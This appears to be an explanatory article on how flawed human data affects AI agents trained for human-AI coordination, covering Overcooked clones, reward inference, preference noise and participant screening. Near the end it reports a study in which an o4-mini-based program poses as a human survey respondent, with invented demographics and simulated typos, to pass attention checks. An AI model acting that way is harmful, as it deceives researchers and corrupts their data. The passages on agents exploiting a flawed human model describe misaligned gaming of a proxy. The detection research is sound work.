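Nikolaidis and colleagues built a robot arm that estimated a person's adaptability, α, from their recent joystick movements. The task was to pick up one of two bottles, and the robot was programmed with the better choice. It kept moving toward that bottle if the person seemed adaptable and otherwise followed the person's preference. In an experiment with 51 people, this worked better than always following the person's preference, and participants' trust in the robot remained high. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) attributes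 the advantage to the large number of people who adapted to the robot.

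## How errors in the data become errors in the trained agent

Participants' errors affect an agent differently depending on how researchers use the data. If researchers build a human model from recorded play and train the agent alongside it, the agent learns wrong expectations about its partner, which tend to show up as a low team score when it plays with real people. If they instead infer a reward from people's choices, the agent learns the wrong goal. This is harder to notice, because the agent can get the maximum inferred reward while doing something nobody wanted.

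### Mistakes that compound

A behaviour clone learns only from situations people got into. If it makes a move people rarely make, it can reach a position the recordings hardly cover, where its next move is little better than a guess. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes this as an inability to get back on track.

Suppose a clone makes such a mistake with probability ε at each step and then wastes the rest of the game. A game of H steps offers H chances to go wrong, and each mistake costs half the game on average, so the expected loss is:

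wasted steps ≈ εH²/2

This is a slight overestimate, because a clone that never recovers can go off course only once. If the clone recovers after k steps, the loss is only about εkH. With one mistake per 1,000 steps, a clone that never recovers wastes about 70 steps of a 400-step game and about 250 steps of an 800-step game. A clone that recovers in five steps wastes about 2 steps of the shorter game and 4 of the longer one.

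The clones that Carroll and colleagues trained for Overcooked had this problem when they kept walking into each other. Two people seldom stay face to face for long, so the recordings probably contained few examples of how to get unstuck. A rule that made a stuck clone act at random helped it recover sooner, but didn't prevent it from getting stuck.

How badly errors compound depends on the task. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), the problem is milder when situations and actions come from a fixed list, as in Overcooked. It cites a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that a different training objective can stop the error from growing with the length of the task. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions, such as setting the angle of a robot's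 joint, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, and that longer demonstrations don't help. Results from kitchen games may therefore understate the problems that cloned models cause in robotics.

In Hanabi, Dizdarević and colleagues found that their clones followed human conventions closely but generalised poorly. Average scores in three-player games were well below the median, especially when two of the players were clones. Occasional disastrous games would produce this pattern.

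A clone can also miss a rare convention. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, compared how often plays in Hanabi failed with how often they would have failed if hints had only their literal meaning. In 425 human games, plays failed 26 percentage points less often than the literal meaning predicted. The gap was 61 points when a colour hint signalled a card it didn't touch, but such plays made up 2.6% of all plays. A clone could predict 97% of plays correctly without having learned this convention, and an agent trained with that clone would have no reason to learn the convention either.

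Some apparent randomness in people's play is a reaction to what they think their partner will do. In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024), a model built from human play predicted people's actions with 61% accuracy, which rose to 73% when it also estimated what people believed about the AI's intentions.

### Agents that exploit the human model

A best response to a clone can include tricks that work only because the clone behaves differently from real people. Suppose an agent meets its partner in a narrow passage. Pushing ahead saves 4 steps if the partner gives way and loses 6 if not, so it saves steps on average only if the partner gives way more than 60% of the time. The clone gives way 80% of the time, but real people do so only 50% of the time. The agent learns to push ahead because this saves an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2 steps per meeting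 with the clone, but it loses an average of 1 step per meeting with real people.

The rule for stuck clones could encourage the same behaviour, since the clone will take a different action whenever an agent blocks its way for three steps. Carroll and colleagues don't report that any agent learned to do this.

Even random errors in a human model can become a bias. Suppose ten strategies work equally well with real people, but the model scores each one too high or too low by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring strategy will be overestimated by about 15 points on average. With 100 strategies, the overestimate grows to about 25 points. A more thorough search therefore increases the overestimate of the agent's performance, unless the human model improves too.

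A competent clone can cause a different problem by doing too much of the work. Carroll and colleagues found that in most kitchens, agents trained with a good clone from the start let it earn the points and never learned to play well. They solved this by starting the agents in self-play and gradually switching to the clone. This wasn't necessary in Forced Coordination, a kitchen where neither player can score alone.

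### What the first Overcooked study found

Carroll and colleagues (2019) tested whether training with a human model this crude was better than training without one. They compared an agent trained with a clone to agents trained in self-play or in a small population of other agents. In simulation, each agent played 400-step games with a second clone, built from the other half of the recordings.

The self-play and population agents scored very well with partners like themselves. They struggled even to match the score of a behaviour clone in the same role when paired with the test clone. The agent trained with a different clone did much better, though not as well as an agent trained with the test clone itself. Carroll and colleagues attribute that gap to the differences between the two clones.

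They then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one of the three agents. The type of agent had a significant effect on the score (F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < 0.01). The agent trained with a clone scored higher than both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01). It scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the remaining agents in the other two.

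The advantage was missing in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the clones were very poor models of people. Carroll and colleagues suspect the agent still had wrong expectations in those two kitchens. In the other kitchens, most clones playing with themselves scored about as well as an average human.

The result is less certain than the reported p-values suggest. The researchers removed 41 games, including many in which people seemed to be testing the agent's limits instead of cooperating. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play was no longer significant (p = 0.06). The paper reports the overall effect as F(2, 250) = 4.10, p < 0.01, but that F statistic gives a p-value of about 0.018.

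The researchers also tested planners, programs that search for the best sequence of moves, in two of the kitchens. A planner given an exact model of the test clone did well. A planner that relied on the other clone did much worse, because it and its partner often got stuck in loops that lasted for the rest of the game. To keep the computation manageable, both players always took their most probable action, so nothing random could break a loop. The failure therefore shows how fragile exact planning with a wrong model can be, but it is weaker evidence about agents that learn with a partner whose actions vary.

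Carroll and colleagues mainly found that training an agent with even a crude model of people worked better than training it without one. Self-play also builds in an assumption about the partner, namely that it will act like a copy of the agent, but the models cloned from human play predicted people's actions much better than the self-play agents did.

The clone may have helped because its erratic play exposed the agent to more situations, not because it was human-like. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because population training and planning should also make agents more robust, yet agents built with those methods had similar trouble. Gessler and colleagues later made the explanation more plausible by finding that agents coordinate much better after practising from unfamiliar positions, without any human data.

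Human data may still add something beyond variety. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, the best results with real people came from an agent whose simulated partners drew on human data. Researchers also still test agents with clones. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), for example, pairs agents with a clone throughout training to measure their progress.

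### Inferring values from choices

Reward inference starts with people's choices and looks for a reward that would explain them. It needs an assumption about how people choose. The most common is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of action a is:

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b))

Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a, and the sum runs over all available actions b. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. If β is 0, every action is equally likely, and as β grows, the person comes closer to always picking the best one.

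Suppose a cook can use either of two pots. The nearer pot saves some walking but heats more slowly, so the two are equally good for the team. From habit, the cook picks the nearer one 80% of the time. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model reasons that:

0.8/0.2 = exp(β(Q(near) − Q(far)))

Q(near) − Q(far) = ln(4)/β ≈ 1.39/β

The true difference is 0, but more data narrows the learner's confidence interval around a wrong value. With β = 1, the 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 1.9 after 100 choices and from 1.34 to 1.44 after 10,000.

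An agent that maximises the inferred reward will also exaggerate the habit. The cook uses the far pot 20% of the time, but the agent will use it only if it becomes better by more than 1.39.

The same 80% fits other explanations equally well:

| How often habit decides | Preference the rest of the time | Share of choices for the near pot |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Near pot, by ln(4)/β | 0.8 |
| 60% of the time | None | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 |
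| 75% of the time | Far pot, by ln(4)/β | 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8 |

The first and last rows imply opposite preferences. An experimenter could tell some of these explanations apart by improving the far pot. If β is 1 and the far pot's value to the cook rises by 3, a cook with no habit will use the near pot 17% of the time, while one who acts out of habit 60% of the time will still use it 62% of the time. This test works only because the experimenter knows how much the improvement is worth to the cook and what form the habit takes.

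### Why behaviour alone can't reveal goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a combination of a reward and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the person's goals into behaviour, including all their biases.

For any behaviour and any reward, there is a planner that produces that behaviour when given that reward, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward is. So even a perfect record of what a person would do in every situation is compatible with every possible reward.

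Armstrong and Mindermann found that some of the simplest explanations of a person's behaviour are absurd, so preferring simplicity is not enough to identify what the person wants. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. The person might want nothing and just happen to act this way, might be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do at each moment, or might want the opposite and always choose the worst option. These explanations are simple because each requires little more than a description of the behaviour itself.

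Any sensible explanation of a person's behavior has an alternative that is about equally simple, in which the person has the opposite goals and chooses the actions that serve them worst. So when a cook delivers soups, we can't tell from simplicity alone whether the cook wants to deliver them and is competent, or wants to avoid delivering them and is bad at it.

These results hold for programming languages that can express basic operations, such as negating a reward, in a few symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann go on to conjecture that a realistic account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones. Their reason is that such an account needs a lot of detail, for instance about how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision.

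People nevertheless infer one another's goals constantly, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable, which they can't have learned from observing behaviour alone. Researchers who use Overcooked make such an assumption when they treat the game's score as the players' goal. Choosing an assumption is much harder for a household robot whose owner has never stated their goals.

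### How accurate the human model must be

Every model of human behavior will be somewhat wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward, but they also gave conditions under which this can't happen.

The negative result applies to tasks with continuous actions. For any dataset and any assumed model, Hong and colleagues can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible squared distance between two rewards.

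In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the learner has to infer whether they prefer high or low numbers. The person behaves as the learner's model assumes unless they have an extreme preference for low numbers, in which case they are vastly more likely than the model predicts to pick from a tiny range around the one number in the data. That number is therefore strong evidence of the extreme preference, but the learner's model doesn't account for this. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, because the person's bias has to affect exactly the actions that the researchers happened to record.

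The positive result puts a limit on the average error:

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × model error

The model error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real and assumed choice probabilities, averaged over the situations the person actually visits. The constant c reflects how sharply the data distinguish different rewards. If people would behave much the same whatever they wanted, c is small and the limit allows a large error.

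The theorem requires choices to respond smoothly to changes in the reward. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as some reward rises, it must not become more likely again as the reward rises further. Hong and colleagues show that even a simple navigation task can break this condition.

They also tested the idea with recordings of 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer where the pad was, and its error fell steadily as the researchers changed its model of the human from a near-optimal pilot to a clone of the players.

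This result is encouraging, but the test was favourable because the clone itself served as the "true" human, and every change moved the model directly towards it. In practice, an improvement to the model may correct one bias and leave others in place.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that, for a wide range of human models, even a tiny error in the person's assumed discount factor or in the assumed effects of actions can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, found only a proportionate effect from such errors. The main difference is that Hong and colleagues assume the data identify a single reward. Without that assumption, several rewards can explain the same behaviour under one discount factor but imply different behaviour under another.

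Errors in β are less serious. The 2024 paper proves that the Boltzmann model tolerates all of them. In the two-pot example, halving β would double the inferred difference but wouldn't change which pot seems better. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the Boltzmann model also tolerates many other errors, while a model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates none. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the exact conditions. But the cook's habit is a different kind of error, and no finite value of β would lead the learner to conclude that the pots are equally good.

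### When irrational behaviour is more informative

A perfectly rational cook always uses the better pot, whether it is better by 0.1 or by 10. A Boltzmann cook with β = 1 uses it about 52% of the time in the first case and almost always in the second, so the rate of this cook's mistakes indicates how much better the pot is.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) examined this effect by simulating several biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They gave each simulated person a known reward and measured how well a learner could infer it. When the learner knew the person's exact bias, most of the biases made inference more accurate than perfect rationality did, at least at some strengths.

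In one simulation, a driver had one of four possible rewards, which differed in how much the driver valued speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever the reward. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead also merged, unless speed mattered enough to drive off the road to overtake. Identifying one reward out of four takes ln(4), or about 1.39, units of information. The behavior of the driver who planned three steps ahead provided 0.70 units, about enough to halve the possibilities, while that of the driver who planned seven steps ahead provided 0.004.

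The benefit disappears if the learner assumes the wrong bias. When it used the standard Boltzmann model for people with other biases, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person may go to a small nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one farther away. The learner then wrongly concludes that the distant reward isn't much more valuable to them.

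This doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues' positive result, which guarantees a small error only when the human model is nearly right. Chan and colleagues also found that a learner given the type of bias, but not its strength, often did much better than one using the Boltzmann model. However, all their people were simulated, and each had a single bias from a known list. Real participants may have several biases at once, including some that nobody has described.

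### Simulated teachers with known flaws

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) used simulated teachers, who compare two short clips of a robot's behaviour, so that the researchers would know exactly which answers were wrong. The teacher knows the true reward, and the researchers add one flaw at a time.

Their "Oracle" teacher always picks the better clip. "Stoc" follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, and "Mistake" gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. "Skip" gives no answer when both clips are poor, and "Equal" marks a tie when the clips are close. "Myopic" gives more weight to the end of a clip, multiplying the weight of each reward by 0.9 for every step further back. In a 50-step clip, the last seven steps count for slightly more than the other 43 combined.

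Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, but often did poorly with Stoc and Mistake. On the difficult task of making a four-legged robot walk, Skip and Equal were more useful than Oracle. A teacher who skips pointless comparisons or marks close ones as equal may therefore help more than one who always states a preference.

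According to *Residual Reward Models* (2025), Stoc errs mainly on close comparisons, while Mistake errs equally often on close and easy ones, producing labels that no reward can explain. If one clip is better by 5 points, Stoc picks the wrong one 0.7% of the time and Mistake 10% of the time. A learner that fits the Boltzmann model with β = 1 to many of Mistake's answers would estimate the difference as ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, which is less than half its true size.

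Real mistakes probably depend on what the teacher sees. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of such mistakes on *RIME* (2024), a learning method that tries to filter out wrong labels. The table shows the average final score for a simulated running robot, where higher is better.

| Which comparisons the teacher gets wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
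|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Those between similar clips | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Those the reward model is least sure of | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| A mixture of the last two kinds | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0.04 |

Each figure averages only five runs, which often varied widely, so the small differences mean little. The collapse at 40% is clear, but it comes from a rather artificial teacher, whose mistakes follow the reward model's uncertainty as it changes during training. Real people can't see that uncertainty, although they may find some of the same comparisons difficult.

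The pattern also varied between tasks. When 30% of labels were wrong, a two-legged walking robot scored higher if the mistakes followed the reward model's uncertainty than if they were random (498 against 363). Filtering didn't reliably help. On the running task, at least one of three methods without a filter beat *RIME* in 94% of the cases tested.

Mistakes on similar clips can be fairly harmless, because similar behaviour usually earns a similar reward. *TREND* (2025) reports that AI models that interpret images can get up to 40% of comparisons wrong when used as teachers. When Li and colleagues used such models to teach an agent to balance a pole on a cart, the smallest model got 46% wrong, mostly between similar images, but the agent still learned the task, scoring −201. When the same share of labels was wrong at random, the agent failed completely, scoring −2,237.

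## Detecting unreliable participants and data

Researchers can keep some faulty data out of an agent's training by screening participants before the task, testing their attention during it, and inspecting the recordings or comparing the answers afterwards. Every check misses some careless participants and excludes some careful ones, and the people it excludes may resemble partners the agent will meet later.

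### Screening and attention checks

Screening starts on the recruitment platform. For the survey in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) admitted only adults in the United States whose earlier work had an approval rate above 98%. On Mechanical Turk, they also required at least 100 approved tasks, which excludes newcomers.

A comprehension test then checks that participants understand the rules, such as how many onions go into a soup. People who fail may be careless or may not know the language well. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found that many apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the payment. A kitchen game requires few words, so some of these people could be useful participants if the instructions were translated.

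An attention check is a question with a known answer that anyone who reads it should get right. In *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life*, 509 people had to type the word "fiSH" with exactly those capitals, and the researchers excluded the 69 who didn't. Some of the 69 may have read the instruction but corrected the odd capitals out of habit.

Suppose 10% of participants click at random, an attention check has four options, and 5% of attentive participants fail it by mistake. Excluding everyone who fails removes 7.5% of the sample who were clicking at random and 4.5% who were attentive, so three in eight of the excluded participants were paying attention. Random clickers fall from 10% of the original sample to 2.8% of those who remain. A second check of the same kind reduces their share to 0.8%, but nearly half of all the participants excluded by the two checks were attentive.

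### Repeated questions

Repeating a question can expose random answers even when nobody knows the right one, but ordinary people also change their answers. The consistency rates in Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study imply that a person's two answers match about 76% of the time on a divisive question and about 98% of the time on one where nearly everyone agrees. Random answers to a two-option question match half the time.

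The table shows what two possible rules would do, assuming that each pair of answers is independent.

| Rule | Random answerers excluded | Ordinary participants excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat six divisive questions and require four matches | 66% | 15% |
| Repeat six easy questions and require five matches | 89% | 0.6% |

Repeated easy questions are much better than hard ones for catching careless participants, although they reveal little about how stable a person's real preferences are. The options also need to swap positions between repeats, or someone who always clicks on the left will appear consistent.

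### Play logs

A recording of a game contains every move and its timing, so researchers can look for long pauses or actions repeated over and over. These signs are ambiguous in a cooperative game. A player whose cook stands still may have left the computer, but may also be waiting for the soup or letting the partner pass.

Response times can help identify bots as well as estimate preferences. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, examined 39 participants recruited through Prolific for a reaction-time task. Human response times usually have a long tail of slow responses, vary more when they are slower on average, and depend partly on the previous response. Several participants' times lacked some of these patterns and looked more like numbers a simple program had drawn independently from a bell curve.

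The researchers could not confirm that these participants were bots. Three tests on 39 people make 117 comparisons. If each test wrongly flagged 5% of humans, about six flags would appear by chance even if all 39 were human. A game would also need its own baseline from participants known to be human, because each player's timing depends on their partner.

### Dropping low-scoring games

Carroll and colleagues used a simpler filter on the human games that trained their Overcooked clones. They removed games that ended early (a full game lasted about 1,200 time steps) and games in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could earn alone.

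| Kitchen | Minimum score | Soups needed | Games kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 220 | 11 | 16 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 280 | 14 | 17 |
| Coordination Ring | 150 | 8 | 16 |
| Forced Coordination | 160 | 8 | 12 |
| Counter Circuit | 180 | 9 | 15 |

The rule can't be applied literally in Forced Coordination, where a person playing alone would score nothing. It makes sense in the other kitchens, because two people who together earn less than one could alone are either hardly trying or getting in each other's way. Each clone is trained on about eight games, so a single idle player would supply about one-sixteenth of its examples of human play.

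A team score doesn't show which player was at fault, or whether anyone was. Suppose that 10% of people are weak players, that pairs form at random, and that one weak player is enough to put a pair below a filter's minimum score. The filter then removes 19 of every 100 pairs. In 18 of those 19, a capable player is coping with a weak partner, and a cooperative agent might need to learn to do the same.

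The filter also removes pairs of capable players who kept blocking each other. A clone trained without these games has fewer examples of how people get in each other's way and how they resolve it. Carroll and colleagues report how many games they kept but not how many they removed, so the size of this loss is unknown.

Their simulated tests couldn't reveal the loss either, because an agent could do well in them and still fail with a beginner. They filtered the recordings before splitting them into training and test halves, so neither half contained the weakest pairs. They then trained five clones on each half and picked a test clone that scored slightly higher than the training clone, to imitate the gap between a real person and a model.

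### Removing uncooperative partners

Carroll and colleagues also filtered the games in which their 60 participants played with the finished agents. They removed 15 games with the population-trained agent, 11 with the self-play agent and 15 with the agent trained on a human model. If every participant completed all five kitchens, they removed 41 of 300 games, or about 14%.

Some of these recordings were broken because the person did nothing or the game stopped early. In many others, the person watched the agent or stood in its way. The researchers suspect these people were testing a partner they knew was an AI.

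The average scores were mostly similar with the uncooperative games included, but they varied more, and the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance. The degrees of freedom in the two analyses differ by 26, so the second analysis seems to have restored about 26 of the 41 excluded games. The other 15 were probably broken recordings.

Whether to exclude such people depends on the study's purpose. Someone who isn't trying to make soup reveals little about how well an agent coordinates with a willing partner. But if people commonly test a new machine before cooperating with it, an agent for the public will meet many partners like this, and the filtered scores will overstate its performance. For example, if the excluded 14% of games scored 60 points below the rest, the remaining games would overstate the average by about 8 points.

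Excluding games can also reverse a comparison between agents if an agent causes the behaviour that gets a game removed. Suppose teams with agent A score 100 in 80 games, but in another 20 games the agent frustrates its human partner, who gives up, and the team scores only 20. Teams with agent B score 90 in all 100 games. B has the better average, 90 against 84, but a researcher who removes the games where people gave up will report an average of 100 for A and rank it above B.

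That probably didn't happen in Carroll and colleagues' study. If each agent played about 100 games, chance could explain the differences between the removal rates of 15%, 11% and 15%. But they picked out the games by hand and don't mention hiding which agent was playing. It would be safer to set a rule in advance and apply it without knowing the agent. They did report results with and without the removed games, which lets readers see how much depends on the exclusions. The removed games can also be used to test separately how well the agent plays with a difficult partner.

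### Agreement between raters

For ratings there is usually no score to filter on, so researchers often check whether raters agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who call almost every clip "cooperative" will agree most of the time without watching. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would match if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

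If two raters each label 90% of clips correctly and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of clips. When half the clips are cooperative, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. When 95% are cooperative, each rater labels 86% of clips as cooperative, chance agreement rises to about 76%, and kappa falls to 0.25, even though the raters are just as accurate. A team could therefore see kappa drop during training only because its agent had improved and uncooperative clips had become rare.

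*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) uses a similar example and arrives at a kappa slightly below zero. The calculation uses the raters' accuracy where the formula requires their agreement, which exaggerates the drop, but the paper's point holds.

They also describe a more serious fault in kappa, which counts raters as agreeing when they make the same mistake. Two people who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question have a kappa of 1. A low kappa also doesn't show which rater is unreliable.

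### The Dawid-Skene method

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate each person's error rate when nobody knows the true answers. Their example was patient records, where several doctors may note different answers from the same patient. The method works in a loop:

1. Guess the true label of each item, for instance by majority vote.
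2. Estimate each rater's accuracy by comparing their answers with those guesses.
3. Work out the labels again, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo compare two clips, A and B, which are equally likely to be the better one. Ana is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Cleo 60%. Ana picks A, while Ben and Cleo pick B. The majority verdict is B. But if A is better, Ana is right and the other two are wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, the probability of these answers is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that A is better is therefore:

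0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8

This amounts to a vote in which each person's weight is ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)). Ana's weight is 2.20 and Ben's is 0.41, so she outweighs five people as accurate as Ben but not six. An unweighted majority vote of these three raters is right 79% of the time, less often than Ana alone.

The method has to estimate these accuracies from how often each rater is outvoted, which is 18% of comparisons for Ana and 24% each for Ben and Cleo. The table shows the simplest version of the method, with one accuracy per rater, applied to a very large set of comparisons.

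| Round | Estimated accuracy, Ana | Estimated accuracy, Ben and Cleo | Probability of A when only Ana picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| After very many rounds | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The procedure keeps the majority's verdict for five rounds before switching to Ana's. Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure", and a team that stopped it before the switch would get the wrong answer here.

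The full method estimates, for each true label, how often each rater gives each possible label. It can then correct for a rater who is too generous, and it ignores one who says "cooperative" 90% of the time whatever the clip shows. But on a five-point scale it has to estimate 20 numbers per rater instead of one, and *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that it often overfits small datasets.

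*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) used simulated raters to compare two ways of combining three labels per item. Dawid-Skene recovered 88.7% of the true labels, and majority vote recovered 85.4%. The gap was larger when the raters' errors depended on the true label (88.1% against 79.4%). With real raters, the gain could be smaller.

### When raters share a bias

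The Dawid-Skene method assumes that, for a given true label, one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely (*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, 2024). A bias that raters share breaks this assumption. The method rates people by how well they agree with their peers, which *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls "a popularity contest for labels".

Suppose five people judge whether an agent helped its team. In 30% of the clips, the agent goes along with a bad plan. Four raters call this helpful because they like how agreeable the agent is, while Dana correctly calls it harmful. On the other clips, all five are almost always right. The method will estimate that Dana is about 70% accurate and the others nearly perfect. If it estimates the others' accuracy at 98%, it will assign Dana's verdict on a disputed clip a probability of about 1 in 2.5 million of being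 correct. Collecting more ratings from the same people would reinforce the error.

To catch this bias, researchers need some clips whose true label they already know. These must include the kind of clip that triggers the bias, because Dana and the others would appear equally accurate on the rest.

*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab et al., 2026) compared the probabilities that aggregation methods assign to their labels with the labels' actual accuracy on 39 sets of human labels. Dawid-Skene was generally overconfident and majority vote underconfident. On one set, where ten people judged whether one sentence followed from another, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6.8 percentage points for Dawid-Skene and 16.9 for majority vote. The paper also proved that the ideal weighted vote has no such gap if its model of the raters is correct, so mistakes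 that raters share are one likely cause of the overconfidence. Averaging the two methods' probabilities and then rescaling them on items with known labels reduced the gap.

Dawid-Skene also assumes that each item has a true label. If 60% of people go clockwise round Coordination Ring and 40% go anticlockwise, it would treat the smaller group as inaccurate, although both directions work. The method therefore suits factual judgements about play better than choices between conventions.

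### Participants who use AI

All these checks are based on the assumption that a person is answering. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes surveys with OpenAI's o4-mini model. It answers as a person with an invented age, education and income, keeps a record of its earlier answers, and types one key at a time with occasional typos. In 6,000 attempts at 20 standard attention checks, it made 10 errors. When the instructions were for humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it typed 17 every time.

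This shows what such a program can do, but not how many are in use. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that completing one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a platform that checks identities, devices and past behaviour. They also object to lumping such programs together with people who get help from a chatbot. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

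Several studies have since estimated how common AI use is. Xu and Malkin used keystrokes, pasting and the answers themselves to look for open-ended answers that people had written with a language model. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a keystroke analysis of 928 people on Prolific. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave people on seven platforms tests designed to catch AI agents. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covers 5,200 people on ten platforms and uses an automated check.

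| Study | What it counted | Mechanical Turk | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Answers written with a language model | Over 80% | Under 10% (Prolific) |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research* | Pasted text or too few keystrokes | Not included | About 9% (Prolific) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failure on any of five tests | 41% | 6% (Prolific) to 20% (Qualtrics) |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality* | Detection by the automated check | 11–16% | 1% or less |

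The figures differ partly because the studies measured different things. A person who pastes in a chatbot's answer may fail a typing test but pass a check for automated agents. Mechanical Turk did by far the worst in these studies. It stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, but many older datasets came from it. Carroll and colleagues also recruited participants there, but before today's chatbots existed.

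Surveys open to anyone with the link can fare even worse. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that was expected to draw about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week, the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

### How well detection works

Zhang and colleagues measured how often humans fail their tests by giving them to 211 people in person. More than 16% of these people failed certain tests, so the researchers didn't use those tests to estimate how common agents were. Only 2.4% of the people failed at least one of the five remaining tests, while every commercial agent with simple instructions did. If the tests catch all agents, the 6% failure rate on Prolific implies that about (6 − 2.4)/(100 − 2.4) = 3.7% of respondents there were agents. Some of these may instead have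 been people who pasted text or looked up answers.

A designer who knew every detail of the tests built an agent that the tests never detected. The agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. Nobody would profit from it at that price, but cheaper models could change this, so Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to vary their tests.

The automated check in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality* correctly sorted 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by humans, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Prolific developed the check and paid for the study. Westwood objected that outsiders can't verify the results because the company hasn't released the tool. The flagged responses were poor and inconsistent, more like those of old-fashioned scripts than modern chatbots. The study also found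 that differences in quality between human participants on different types of platform mattered several times more than AI did.

Copying and pasting is a weaker sign. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question, though some may only have wanted a translation.

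A minimum score would not remove participants who use AI. In the keystroke analysis, flagged participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so a filter like Carroll and colleagues' would keep them and drop weak but honest players. The flagged participants answered questionnaires less consistently, so repeating questions is a more promising way to detect them.

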